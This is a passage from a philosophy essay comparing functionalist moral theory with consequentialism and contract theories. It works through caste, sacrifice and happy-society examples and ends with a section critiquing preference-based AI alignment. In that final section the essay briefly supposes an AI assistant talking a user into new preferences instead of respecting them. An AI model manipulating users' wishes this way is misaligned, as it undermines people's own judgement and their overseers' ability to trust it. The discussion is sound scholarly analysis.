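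A functionalist who thinks that a society's health matters apart from anyone's good has to reject the third premise. Suppose that Ann and Ben are the last people who know how to run the village assembly, and that each will die without a certain medicine. If both die, the next town will absorb the village, and nobody else will be worse off. The village can again toss a coin to decide whether to save both or neither, or to decide which one to save. Everyone's prospects are the same under both plans, but only the second guarantees that the village survives. Someone who values the village for its own sake will prefer the second plan, and the third premise rules out that preference. Harsanyi intended this, because he wanted moral judgements to make no appeal to "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values". Rejecting only the second premise wouldn't help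 the functionalist, because moral value would still depend entirely on how things go for individuals.

The theorem doesn't quite establish utilitarianism either, because the weights need not be equal. A landowner in the caste society could accept every premise and still count each landowner ten times as much as each farmer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk rule this out by adding a principle of impartiality, on which it makes no moral difference who has which level of well-being.

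Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected that the utilities in the theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If Ann and Ben have five units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If Ann has ten and Ben has none, the sum is only about 3.2, although total well-being is the same. So the theorem is compatible with prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) try to answer this objection by starting with an observer who already accepts classical utilitarianism and extending the observer's judgements to lotteries. But that helps only people who already find classical utilitarianism plausible.

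Gustafsson and Kowalczyk still think the theorem is important because it connects inequality with risk. If it is better for a person to have a moderately good life for certain than to gamble on doubling it or losing everything, we should also give priority to the worse off. A utilitarian has to say the gamble is just as good, which is hard to believe.

### Diamond's objection

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, challenged the second premise. Suppose Ann and Ben both need a kidney and there is only one. Each has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. If the hospital gives it to Ann, the utilities are (1, 0), which total 1. If the hospital tosses a coin, there is a half chance of (1, 0) and a half chance of (0, 1), so the expected total is also 1. With equal weights, the two policies are equally good. But many people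 would say the coin is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. If so, moral value doesn't obey expected utility theory, which implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either.

Harsanyi's defenders can reply that being passed over without a chance harms Ben. If the harm is 0.1, giving Ann the kidney directly produces a total of only 0.9, so tossing a coin is better. This reply is reasonable if Ben knows what happened, but less convincing if he never finds out, because the hospital still seems to have treated him unfairly even though his life goes no worse.

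The functional account doesn't explain this any better. A public lottery may prevent resentment, which gives a functionalist a reason to hold one, but that reason also disappears if nobody will ever know.

### The trouble with preferences

Some consequentialists measure how well things go for people by whether they get what they prefer. But preferences may adapt to bad circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster discusses this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster contrasts the fox with someone who deliberately trains himself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. The fox's preference changes without his choosing it, so his no longer wanting the grapes is a poor reason not to give him any.

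Sen thought the same thing happens to people who are poor or oppressed for a long time. They learn to take pleasure in small things and stop wanting what they can't get. He described a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers complained of poor health much more often than widows. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect less, not that they were healthier.

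This is a serious problem for anyone who judges the caste society by whether its members are satisfied. Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism makes the problem especially clear. In it, a sympathetic observer has an equal chance of being anyone and must imagine having each person's tastes as well as their place in society. If the farmers have learned not to want land, the observer imagines not wanting it either.

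Copp's version of the functional account escapes this problem because it relies on needs. A farmer needs enough food whether or not he has stopped asking for it. Consequentialists can also measure welfare by needs, so Copp's account has no advantage here over consequentialism in general. But a functionalist who only wants society to be stable has a worse problem than the preference consequentialist. Farmers who have learned to want nothing are unlikely to revolt, so adaptation makes the caste society work better by that standard.

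Utilitarians also need to compare benefits to different people. If a new well would help Ann a lot and Ben a little, they must explain what makes it true that Ann gains more. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends such comparisons using the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of treating the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice as a unit. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, on this measure, a more sensitive person gains more from the same increase in income. The philosopher John Broome, whom Nebel quotes, thinks that we compare people's good in judging whose benefit counts for more. This may describe what we do, but it won't settle an argument between Ann and Ben about who gains more.

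We could try to avoid these comparisons by using only the order in which people rank the options. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that this doesn't work. He considered rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for society, and asked for a rule that meets these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings the individuals have.
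- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No individual is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever anyone else wants.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for example, can't guarantee a consistent ranking. Suppose Ann ranks three options A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Cleo ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option they choose, a majority would prefer another.

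A functionalist doesn't have to count votes, but still faces Arrow's impossibility when combining definitions of health using only their rankings. Suppose that A, B and C are three codes the one-crop island could adopt, and that health can be defined as survival, self-maintenance or resilience. If these three definitions rank the codes as Ann, Ben and Cleo do, it is not obvious which code would make the island healthiest.

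The functionalist can let one definition override the others. This is easier to accept than a dictator among people, because overriding a definition does nobody an injustice. But the functionalist then has to defend the chosen definition, and if it is survival, Sidgwick's objections apply. Another option is to measure how much survival matters compared with resilience, which is as difficult as comparing Ann's good with Ben's. If working well includes meeting people's needs, the functionalist also has to compare Ann's needs with Ben's.

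### Proxy or sacrifice

Suppose that we could measure a society's health perfectly. We could still ask why it matters, and either answer is awkward for the functional account. The argument goes like this:

1. According to the functional account, a moral standard is right because it keeps a system of agents healthy.
2. A system's health matters either only for the sake of individuals or at least partly for its own sake.
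3. If it matters only for the sake of individuals, it is a proxy for their good, and the functional account is a form of consequentialism.
4. If it matters partly for its own sake, improving it could justify harming members even when no individual gains enough to make up for the harm.
5. Therefore, the functional account is either consequentialism with a proxy or a theory that allows people to sacrifice members to the system.

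If Stephen valued a society's health only as a guide to happiness, he was using health as a proxy and was still a utilitarian about what makes laws right. Doctors use blood pressure as a proxy in the same way. They try to lower high blood pressure because it causes strokes and is easier to measure than the risk of a stroke, but they would stop prescribing a drug that lowered blood pressure and caused more strokes.

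Copp's theory is close to rule consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best results if people accepted it. Because Copp ties a society's needs to those of its members, a rule consequentialist who cared about basic needs would choose much the same code as Copp.

The third step doesn't follow, however, because we can act for people's sake without adding up their good. Metz does this when he asks us to respect each person's capacity for friendship. So a functionalist who cares about health for the sake of individuals doesn't have to be a consequentialist. But they need some theory of what we owe to individuals, and that theory, not the health of the system, would explain why acts are right or wrong.

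The fourth step depends on how much the system matters. A society's health might have only a little value of its own, enough to decide between plans that are equally good for everyone. The functional account would then almost never require anyone to die for the society's health, but it would also almost never disagree with consequentialism. If the society's health matters enough to make a difference regularly, it could sometimes outweigh a serious harm to a person. Rawls's objection about the separateness of persons applies to utilitarians too, but they at least have to show that other people gain more than the victim loses.

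### Taylor on shared goods

The philosopher Charles Taylor rejects the choice between what is good for separate individuals and what is good for a group over and above them. *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* (Keba, 2010) explains that Taylor starts with ordinary public goods such as national defence. An army protects everyone at once, but the safety of each citizen fully explains why that is good. Taylor thinks a language or a culture is different. Your words have meaning only as part of a whole language that you didn't create, and that language is more than a collection of things people have said. Similarly, what you do and admire makes sense only within a culture. He argues that if we value people's ability to act, we should value the culture that makes it possible.

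Taylor also denies that a culture is just a means to good experiences. According to Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995)*, Taylor thinks it is a fantasy that we could get the same goods in some other way. No one can get what a musician gets from music without a musical culture, whereas a traveler can reach the next town by train or by car.

Chandran Kukathas objects that nothing can be good unless it is good for someone, and that only individuals can enjoy things. Keba replies that Taylor can agree, because he doesn't think that groups are persons with interests. Taylor claims that some goods are good for us together and make no sense if we consider each person alone. Keba himself objects that culture depends on further conditions, such as the facts of birth and death, so it is arbitrary to stop at culture when we look for what makes action possible. Culture may still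 be valuable if this objection is right, but being necessary for action doesn't make something valuable for its own sake. Air is also necessary for action, and it matters only because of what it does for those who breathe it.

Taylor may be right that we can't understand the value of music by studying one listener at a time. But a consequentialist can accept this and say that people's lives go better when they share a culture. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't require that Ann's good be something she could have enjoyed alone. Taylor's view differs in practice from consequentialism only if a government may preserve a culture even when this makes some people worse off than they would be without it. Taylor defends autonomy for Quebec partly so that its people can preserve their culture together. Suppose some parents there would give their children a better life by bringing them up in English. If stopping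 them would benefit other French speakers, a consequentialist can weigh those benefits too. But if the government may stop them for the sake of French itself, it imposes a loss on them for something other than individuals' good.

Even when a culture is clearly valuable, someone has to pay for it. In *Why the Intrinsic Value of Public Goods Matters*, Ferdman asks whether people who would prefer more cycle lanes should have to help pay for the humanities. We can't work out how to share the cost just from the fact that the good is shared. The caste society also has a culture. Its weddings and festivals may mean a great deal to everyone, and part of their meaning is that some families rank above others.

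### Boyd on goods that sustain one another

Richard Boyd's theory is more promising because it specifies what a healthy arrangement would contain. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) begins with things that satisfy important human needs, such as love and friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life, art and recreation. Boyd thinks these goods tend to occur together because, in moderation, they support one another. Friends, for example, can help you find work that suits you, and such work can make you better company for your friends. Some social practices also help keep the goods together, probably including mutual respect, democracy, equal social relations and access to education. Boyd calls this homeostasis, the biologists' term for how a body keeps its temperature steady. He defines moral goodness by the cluster of goods and the mechanisms that sustain it, so an act or policy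 is good to the extent that it promotes these goods or strengthens those mechanisms.

Boyd compares balancing human goods to designing a car. Economy, comfort and performance can conflict, so a good engineer balances them, and a very good one finds a way to improve them all. He thinks we have to discover through historical experiments which social arrangements do the same for human goods. For instance, he thinks people could see how deeply peculiar slavery was only after they had drawn moral lessons from the first experiments with democracy.

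Boyd's view answers some of the earlier difficulties. On his view, a miserable society can't be good, however long it lasts. He also uses "healthy" as an example of a word for a cluster, and expects that sometimes there will be no fact about which of two things is healthier. A functionalist could therefore say that none of the three codes for the island is healthiest, and stop looking for a complete ranking. That is a sensible way to avoid Arrow's theorem, but the islanders still have to choose a code.

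Boyd describes his view as a non-utilitarian form of consequentialism, and still did so in *Finite beings, finite goods* (2003). He seems to be right, since the mechanisms in his account matter because they sustain goods in people's lives. Adams rejects consequentialism, but in his reply to Boyd's article, *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good* (2003), he called Boyd's position the most plausible and promising version of naturalist moral realism.

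It is also unclear whose goods have to support one another. A landowner in the caste society might have friends, education, art and control over his own life, each making the others easier to enjoy, while farmers do the work that makes this possible. Boyd thinks equality probably helps sustain human goods, but this is a prediction, and his own account of art gives some reason to doubt it. He says people could explore their need for art only once some classes had the leisure to make and enjoy it. If inequality can help sustain such goods for a few people, Boyd has to explain why everyone else has a claim to them. He says that, on a consequentialist theory, justice and obligation follow from the good, but he doesn't say how.

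### Verdicts on the three societies

The table compares a consequentialist who adds up welfare with two kinds of functionalist. One considers only whether a society will last. The other, like Copp, asks whether the society meets its needs by enabling its members to meet theirs.

| | Consequentialist | Functionalist about lasting | Functionalist about needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste society | Wrong if reform would increase total welfare | Acceptable | Wrong if another code would meet needs better |
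| Happy society | Wrong if collapse costs more welfare than restraint would | Wrong | Wrong |
| Sacrifice society | Permissible if collapse would cost more welfare than the mines do | Permissible | Depends on whether it must meet every member's needs or only most members' |

The consequentialist's verdict on the caste society, like Copp's, depends on a prediction about the effects of reform. Copp and the consequentialist will probably both condemn caste, but neither can say that it would be wrong even if it were the most productive system.

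The happy society allows a clearer comparison, because its members know the facts and still don't want to change. A consequentialist who counts future people will object that the last generation will suffer. Suppose instead that this generation chooses to have no children and lives out its life in comfort, while a neighbouring country's population grows by the same number of equally happy people. Total welfare is then no lower, so the consequentialist has no objection. A functionalist can still say that something has been lost. Many people would agree, just as they regret the death of a language even when its last speakers' grandchildren are doing well speaking another.

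Suppose that the sacrifice society has 100,000 people, and that in each generation ten miners lose forty years of life each, or 400 years in total. If the society's collapse would shorten everyone's life by just one year, people would lose 100,000 years in total. A utilitarian should therefore keep the mines open, and could only add, with Diamond, that the officials should choose the miners by a fair lottery. Now suppose that the neighbouring countries would take everyone in, and that people would live just as well there. The utilitarian would then close the mines, but a functionalist who values the society for its own sake has to ask whether its survival is worth ten lives in every generation. If it obviously isn't, any value a society has of its own must be small compared with the lives of the people in it.

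## Comparison with contractualism and contractarianism

Some contract theorists deny that a society has any value of its own. In *A Society of Individuals* (2016), for example, David Gauthier describes a society that exists only so that its members can better pursue their own good. Like Copp, contract theorists judge sets of rules rather than individual acts. But they think the right rules are those that everyone would agree to, or that nobody could reasonably reject. A rule therefore has to be acceptable from each person's point of view, and keeping the society working isn't enough to justify it.

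### Who agrees, and why

Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, restates and revises a test that he proposed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). The test is roughly this:

An act is wrong if, for every principle that would permit it, someone could reasonably reject that principle.

To reject a principle reasonably, you need an objection to how it would affect your own life, and you have to weigh that objection against other people's objections to the alternatives. Suppose a rule makes drivers slow down near a school. The rule adds two minutes to your drive, but without it cars would hit some of the children, so your objection fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the people in this test know their own circumstances and take account of one another because they want to be able to justify themselves to one another.

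Scanlon somewhat regrets calling this view "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an agreement. He thinks morality rests on the reasons individuals have for accepting or rejecting principles. If someone asks why we should care about morality, he answers that living with others on terms we can justify to them is a way of life we have good reason to want. He doesn't see how anyone could give a deeper answer.

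In Rawls's original position, people choose principles of justice from behind what *Justice as Fairness* calls a "veil of ignorance". It hides even their intelligence, their strength and what they value in life, so nobody can design the principles to suit themselves. Rawls argues that they would choose equal basic liberties for everyone, followed by fair equality of opportunity, and also the difference principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that this principle allows economic inequalities only if they make the worst-off members of society better off than any other economic system would. Rawls ultimately grounds his principles in the fairness of a choice among free and equal people. They apply to a society's main institutions and don't directly cover everything one person does to another.

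In the contractarian theory of Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), people bargain knowing who they are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, each wants as much as possible for themselves, but all can gain by cooperating, and moral rules are the terms on which they would agree to do so. Nobody may come to the bargain with an advantage gained by making someone else worse off, a condition Gauthier calls the Lockean proviso, after John Locke. The theory ultimately grounds morality in each person's own interest.

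### Does acceptance explain cooperation?

Functionalists and contract theorists disagree about what makes the rule of promise-keeping binding. A functionalist will say that it binds because it sustains cooperation, which is also why people can accept it. A contract theorist might answer that it binds because people can accept it, and that this is why it sustains cooperation. The two causal claims can both be true, since people keep rules they accept, then benefit from cooperating, and so have another reason to accept the rules.

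Scanlon's own explanation of promises starts from individuals. Everyone has strong reason to want to be able to give assurances and rely on them, and anyone who would find a promise burdensome can decline to make it. So people could reasonably reject a principle that let promisers do as they liked. They could also reasonably reject one that allowed no exceptions, since breaking a promise may be the only way to help someone in desperate need. But a promise can't lapse whenever breaking it would do slightly more good, because then promises would be worthless.

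A functionalist could use nearly all of this, since a society in which promises were worthless would work badly. Scanlon can agree that people accept the rule partly because it makes cooperation possible, but in his theory cooperation matters only because of what it does for each person.

The difference shows in his Principle of Established Practices. Suppose people need some practice to prevent a result that each has strong reason not to want, and they have widely accepted one that is neither unfair nor needlessly burdensome. Under the principle, violating that practice is wrong. His example is privacy. Societies can draw its boundaries in different places, but once a reasonable convention exists, it is wrong to read a neighbour's letters even if doing so has no further consequences. Functionalists can accept most of this principle, but the condition about unfairness is a problem for them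 because it could release the farmers in the caste society from their code however well the code worked.

Critics suspect that a condition like this makes the test redundant. If people reject a principle because it is unfair, then its unfairness seems to make it wrong, and we don't need to ask who would reject it. Contractualists reply that a person's objection concerns how a principle treats her and doesn't settle whether the principle is wrong. To settle that, we have to compare her objection with the objections other people would have to the alternatives. This answers the critics, but the comparison can be harder to make than the moral judgement it is supposed to explain.

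Scanlon admits as much about a case from Derek Parfit. Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think Grey may refuse. Scanlon explains this by imagining life under a principle that let people demand organs from one another. Nobody could count on keeping an organ, even one they had just received, because someone else might need it more. This is a good reason to reject the principle, but we are surer that Grey may keep his organ than that this reason outweighs White's interest in living longer. Scanlon's explanation therefore has a milder version of the problem The Spectator found in Stephen's, which was that he explained the better known by the less known.

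### Three ways to divide a gain

Suppose Ann and Ben can work together in any of three ways, and each gets nothing if they don't reach a deal.

| Option (Ann, Ben) | Sum | Product | Lower payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 2) | 14 | 24 | 2 |
| (8, 4) | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Both gain from any of these deals, and moving from one deal to another always makes one of them worse off. The sum favours (12, 2). The maximin rule, which makes the lowest payoff as high as possible, favours (5, 5). The Nash product is

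(Ann's payoff − her no-deal payoff) × (Ben's payoff − his no-deal payoff),

and it favours (8, 4). This is the Nash bargaining solution that Binmore expects ideas of fairness to approach in the long run.

Someone in the original position wouldn't know whether she would be Ann or Ben. If she treated the two as equally likely, as Harsanyi's observer does, she would choose (12, 2), which gives her 7 on average. Rawls thinks she should be more cautious because so much is at stake. His difference principle, applied to this small case, favours (5, 5).

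Gauthier originally proposed that bargainers make the largest concession as small as possible, measuring each person's concession as a fraction of the most that person could have gained. Ann could gain at most 12 and Ben 5. At (8, 4), Ann concedes a third of her 12 and Ben a fifth of his 5. At (12, 2), Ben concedes three fifths, and at (5, 5), Ann concedes seven twelfths. The largest concession is smallest at (8, 4), so the bargainers choose that outcome. In 2013 Gauthier replaced this rule with one that makes the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible. This also leads to (8, 4), where Ann gets two thirds of her possible gain and Ben four fifths of his.

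An advantage of the Nash product and Gauthier's rules over the sum and maximin is that they don't require us to compare Ann's good with Ben's, a comparison utilitarians find difficult. Suppose we measure Ben's payoffs in units a third the size, so that the options become (12, 6), (8, 12) and (5, 15). The sum no longer favours the first option, and maximin now favours the second, but the Nash product and Gauthier's rules choose the same option as before.

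The shares depend on what happens without a deal. If Ann could get 5 on her own, the Nash products would be 14, 12 and 0, and Ben would end up with 2. Ann would need him less, though he would be no less deserving or productive. Rawls described a division that reflects bargaining power as "to each according to his threat advantage", and he didn't think it was a principle of justice.

On its own, the functional account doesn't determine which of these options is best, because that depends on what working well means. If it means producing as much as possible, (12, 2) is best. If it means lasting, all three options may qualify, because Ben is better off with 2 than with nothing. But a deal that gives him 2 may not last if he can look for another partner.

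### Does moral judgement follow the Nash product?

*A mutualistic approach to morality* (Baumard, André and Sperber, 2013) presents a theory of how moral judgement evolved. It explains fairness by partner choice, meaning that people choose whom to cooperate with. In *The Origins of Fairness*, Baumard argues that people who offered their partners too little were left out of cooperation, while partners exploited those who offered too much, so the best strategy was to share costs and benefits fairly.

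André (2022) models this idea mathematically in *Moral cognition as a Nash product maximizer*. He assumes that natural selection favours people who look like good partners to invest in, so each person must choose between taking as much as possible now and building a reputation that will bring future benefits. In a simple two-player model, evolution leads people who face this choice to maximise a generalised Nash product. André, Debove, Fitouchi and Baumard (2022) call their account *An evolutionary contractualist theory of morality*.

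We can see roughly why reputation might have this effect. If Ann moves from (12, 2) to (8, 4), she gives up a third of her payoff and doubles Ben's, so anyone watching learns that she is an excellent partner. If she then moves to (5, 5), she gives up more than a third of what she has left and raises Ben's payoff by only a quarter, so she earns less goodwill despite giving up a larger share. In general, the Nash product goes up when Ben's gain grows by a larger factor than Ann's shrinks.

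A generalised Nash product raises each person's gain to some power before multiplying, so that some gains count for more. If we square Ann's gains and leave Ben's alone, the products are 288, 256 and 125, and the best option is (12, 2). The theory therefore doesn't predict a particular division until someone specifies the powers. If researchers could choose the powers after seeing what people consider fair, they could make the theory fit almost any judgement.

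The proposal combines a functional theory with a contract theory. It explains why people have moral judgement by what it does for them, and it describes the content of their judgements as roughly what bargainers would agree to. *Resource rational contractualism* likewise treats moral judgement as an approximation to an ideal bargain. In André's model, however, moral judgement benefits the person who has it by attracting partners, but it need not benefit the society. A band might do better if its members also looked after people nobody wants as partners, but partner choice gives them little reason to do so.

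The hypothesis is also about what moral judgement tracks, not what makes it true. To support a claim about moral truth, it needs the same further premise as Sterelny and Fraser's argument, that moral judgements are about whatever they evolved to track. The premise is harder to accept here, because it implies that Ben really deserves less whenever Ann finds a better alternative to working with him.

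### The Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who says that justice does not exist and that it is sometimes reasonable to break an agreement for gain. Suppose Ben has already helped Ann bring in her harvest, and she has promised to help with his. She is about to move away and nobody else knows about the promise, so repeated play gives her no reason to keep her word. Hobbes replies that a cheat can't count on other people failing to notice, and he wants a powerful sovereign to enforce agreements. These are good answers to most cheats, but Ann can get away with breaking her promise.

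Gauthier tried to show that cheating is irrational even when it would benefit the cheater on that occasion. He contrasts straightforward maximisers, who do whatever benefits them most on each occasion, with constrained maximisers, who keep agreements as long as they expect their partners to keep them too. If people can often tell which kind of person they are dealing with, constrained maximisers will find partners and do better.

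Suppose that half of the population in the dollar game are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate 80% of the time, and otherwise they defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakenly cooperates 20% of the time. Constrained maximisers then average $1.70 a game, and straightforward maximisers $1.40. But if constrained maximisers make this mistake 40% of the time, they average $1.60 and straightforward maximisers $1.80. So constrained maximisers earn more here only if they are fairly good at recognising straightforward maximisers.

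The main objection is that even if it pays to be the kind of person who keeps agreements, it may not be rational to keep a particular one. Ann's honest character may have persuaded Ben to help her, but now that he has helped, she would gain by leaving. Jean Hampton raised a similar difficulty for Hobbes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends to Gauthier: whatever stops people from cooperating before the contract should also stop them from complying with it afterwards. Gauthier thinks people can train themselves not to put their own interests first. Perhaps they can, but if Ann has done so, she helps Ben because she no longer reasons as the Foole does. Michael Moehler argues that Gauthier has then built morality into his account of rationality, when he was supposed to derive morality from it.

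In his later work, Gauthier openly rejects the idea that rational people maximise their own payoffs. He says rational cooperators look for Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no one can gain without someone else losing. But cheating a cooperator in the dollar game also leads to such an outcome, so he can't condemn Ann on that ground alone. Gauthier has to rely on his rule for sharing the gains, and the Foole will ask why he should care about Ben's share.

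A functionalist can say that Ann acts wrongly because a code that requires people to keep such promises serves society best. This holds whether or not honesty benefits her, but it gives her no selfish reason to be honest. Neither does Scanlon's theory, but it explains the wrong in terms of Ben, who has worked all day on her harvest and could reasonably object. That seems closer to the truth than an explanation in terms of society, where the broken promise will go unnoticed.

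### Those with nothing to bargain with

In the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines rational creatures who live among us but are too weak to resist us or make us suffer for mistreating them. He thinks we should treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. He adds that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans this way, and had abandoned all restraints of justice and even of humanity toward them.

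Contractarians have trouble avoiding Hume's conclusion, since it is rational to bargain with people only if they can help or harm you. If an AI system ever stopped needing people, we would be in the position of Hume's creatures. The problem already arises for people with severe disabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lawrence Becker's proposal for a social insurance scheme that would provide decent care for anyone who needs it. But people who know they are healthy would want to pay less than people who know they are ill, and Gauthier's bargainers know whether they are healthy. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis suggest that disabled people contribute by trusting those who care for them, which makes cooperation easier for everyone. That may be true and important, but it would be strange if someone too frightened to trust her carers had a weaker claim to care.

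Animals are in an even worse position. One suggestion is that Bob could refuse to make an agreement with Jane unless she gives his dog moral standing. Jane would then owe something to the dog as well as to Bob. However, this protects only animals that somebody with bargaining power cares about, so a stray dog would get no protection.

Scanlon's contractualism can protect weak people much better, because the weight of an objection doesn't depend on the power of the person who has it. Scanlon calls this kind of justification interactive, since I have to take your reasons into account whether or not I care about you. He contrasts it with Gerald Gaus's theory, which requires every person to have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule. If even one person thinks some of the poor don't deserve help, Gaus can't justify a duty to help them. Scanlon questions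 whether this respects the poor.

Scanlon's theory doesn't easily cover animals, because we can't justify ourselves to a pig. He suggests either that our duties to animals belong to a different part of morality or that we could justify our principles to trustees acting for the animals. Utilitarians reply that torturing a pig is wrong because of what the pig feels, and that the trustee is unnecessary. They seem to be right about the pig, but it is less clear that this counts against Scanlon's account of what people owe to one another.

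If a society needs to meet every member's needs, as Copp might say, the functional account protects disabled members whether or not they contribute. If it needs to meet only most members' needs, they are no safer than they are with Gauthier. Either way, any protection they have depends on their membership. Suppose you could save a foreigner drowning in a pond and would only get your coat wet. In his 1998 book, Scanlon argued that it is wrong not to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when you could do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice. A functionalist has to say that a code requiring such rescues would be good for your society, or for some larger one that includes the foreigner. It might be, but your duty to save him shouldn't depend on his belonging to any group.

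The functional account handles future people better than contractarianism does, at least those born into a society whose functions include sustaining itself. We can't bargain with people who won't exist for two hundred years and can do nothing for us. Scanlon's contractualism can include them, because we can ask whether someone who will suffer from a leaking power plant could reasonably reject a principle that allowed us to build it.

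But he has trouble when our choice also determines who will exist. In an example of Parfit's, Mary avoids the slight inconvenience of having a child in summer by having a different child in winter, who has serious ailments but still a life worth living. Mary seems to have acted wrongly. Yet the winter child can hardly complain, because he would never have existed if she had chosen summer, and the summer child doesn't exist to complain. Parfit's solution was to let existing people object on behalf of everyone's well-being, including that of people who might exist. This makes contractualism much more like rule consequentialism. Some contractualists reply that Mary shows too little respect for her future child, whoever it turns out to be. They still need to explain how the winter child could make that complaint.

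### What the contract theories say about the three societies

Everyone in the caste society accepts its rules, but Scanlon asks whether people could reasonably reject them. A farmer can object both to being poor and to a rule that ranks him by birth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about a principle that distributes burdens by race, which fails to respect the people it burdens even if a random principle would burden just as many. Unlike Copp or a utilitarian, Scanlon can therefore condemn caste without predicting that land reform would raise the harvest. Rawls can condemn it too, because nobody behind the veil of ignorance would agree to let birth determine their work and marriage.

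For Gauthier, the verdict depends on how the upper castes got their land. If they seized it, the proviso rules out bargaining from that starting point. If they acquired it without making anyone worse off, the farmers may have to accept a small share. Charles Mills instead uses the idea of a contract to describe how dominant groups have agreed, often tacitly, to exploit everyone else. His "domination contract" fits the caste society rather well. It explains how the landowners cooperate so successfully with one another, but it gives the farmers no reason to accept the arrangement.

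Contract theorists are less certain about the happy society. A contractarian may have no objection to using up the soil, since the people who will go hungry can't bargain with those using it up. He could reply that parents bargain with their children, who will bargain with theirs, but the parents still have most of the power. Rawls has a similar problem, because the parties in the original position know that they all belong to one generation. Scanlon can let the last generation object, unless more careful farming would have changed who met whom and so who was born. If everyone chose to have no children, there would be no later generation to object. A functionalist who judges societies by whether they last can condemn the society in all of these versions.

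In the sacrifice society, ten miners in each generation lose forty years of life each, and collapse would shorten the life of each of the 100,000 members by one year. In his 1998 book, Scanlon compared individuals' objections one at a time. A miner's loss of forty years outweighs any one person's loss of one year, so the miner could reasonably reject the principle that sends him down the mine.

Scanlon has since given up strictly pairwise comparison. If a boat can reach either one stranger on a rock or five on another, he thinks the one has to take account of all five people's reasons, and can't reasonably reject a principle that permits saving them. He argues that equally strong reasons counterbalance each other, which leaves four people with unopposed reasons. This change makes his theory more plausible in the rescue case but less secure in the mining case, because losing one year is not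 equal to losing forty, and his argument doesn't settle whether 100,000 small losses could defeat a miner's objection.

Timing also matters. Suppose the officials choose the miners by lottery. Before the draw, each person has a one in 10,000 chance of losing forty years, an average loss of about a day and a half. Everyone might accept the lottery in advance, because they would lose a year if the society collapsed. The miners would still have a strong objection after the draw. Frances Kamm's ambulance example suggests that people's positions before and after the draw both count. Many people think a city may let its ambulances speed, even though this will sometimes kill a pedestrian. They also think a driver may not refuse to brake for a pedestrian in front of him, even to save the five patients inside. Officials who force a particular man into the mine are more like the driver than like the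 city.

Rawls's equal basic liberties rule out forced labour, so he doesn't have to decide when to ask the miners. Gauthier can say that no miner would agree to die at thirty for nothing, and that the proviso forbids the others to benefit by making him worse off. Gauthier would not object to a mine that paid well enough to attract volunteers. But if the officials can force people into the mines with almost no effort or risk, they have little to gain from bargaining, and Gauthier has to explain why they would be rational to respect the proviso.

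## Proposals to give artificial agents values based on cooperation

An artificial agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out actions towards goals, can also help one person at another's expense. Suppose a landlord has never charged the tenants of his twelve flats for using a ground-floor room. They keep freezers and tools there, and meet there to arrange childcare and run a small fund for anyone who can't pay the rent. A shop would pay him $400 a month for the room, so he asks his AI assistant to draft a notice giving the tenants thirty days to clear it. The notice is lawful, but the tenants' arrangement would probably collapse without the room.

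### Doing what people prefer

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act on human values, and its usual answer is that the assistant should do what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise this approach, which they break down into four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which we can represent by giving each outcome a utility.
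2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and engineers should design AI systems by that standard.
3. An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Engineers rely on the first thesis when they work out what people want from what they choose. In the standard model, the probability that someone makes choice c is

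P(c) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of c),

where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 0, they choose at random. If β is 1 and letting the room is worth one unit more to the landlord than leaving it alone, the model predicts that he will let it about 73% of the time. Developers train chatbots in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, a program estimates a scoring rule that would explain their comparisons, and the developers train the chatbot to score well.

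A choice doesn't reveal the reason for it. The landlord may need the money, dislike the noise, or worry about tenants who are used to acting together. If he only needs money, the tenants could pay him, but that won't help if he wants them to stop meeting. The model also treats mistakes as random, although people make systematic ones. Preferences also change, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people partly form them while dealing with an AI system. If we judge the assistant only by whether the landlord gets what he says he wants, we can't tell whether it respected his wishes or talked him into new ones.

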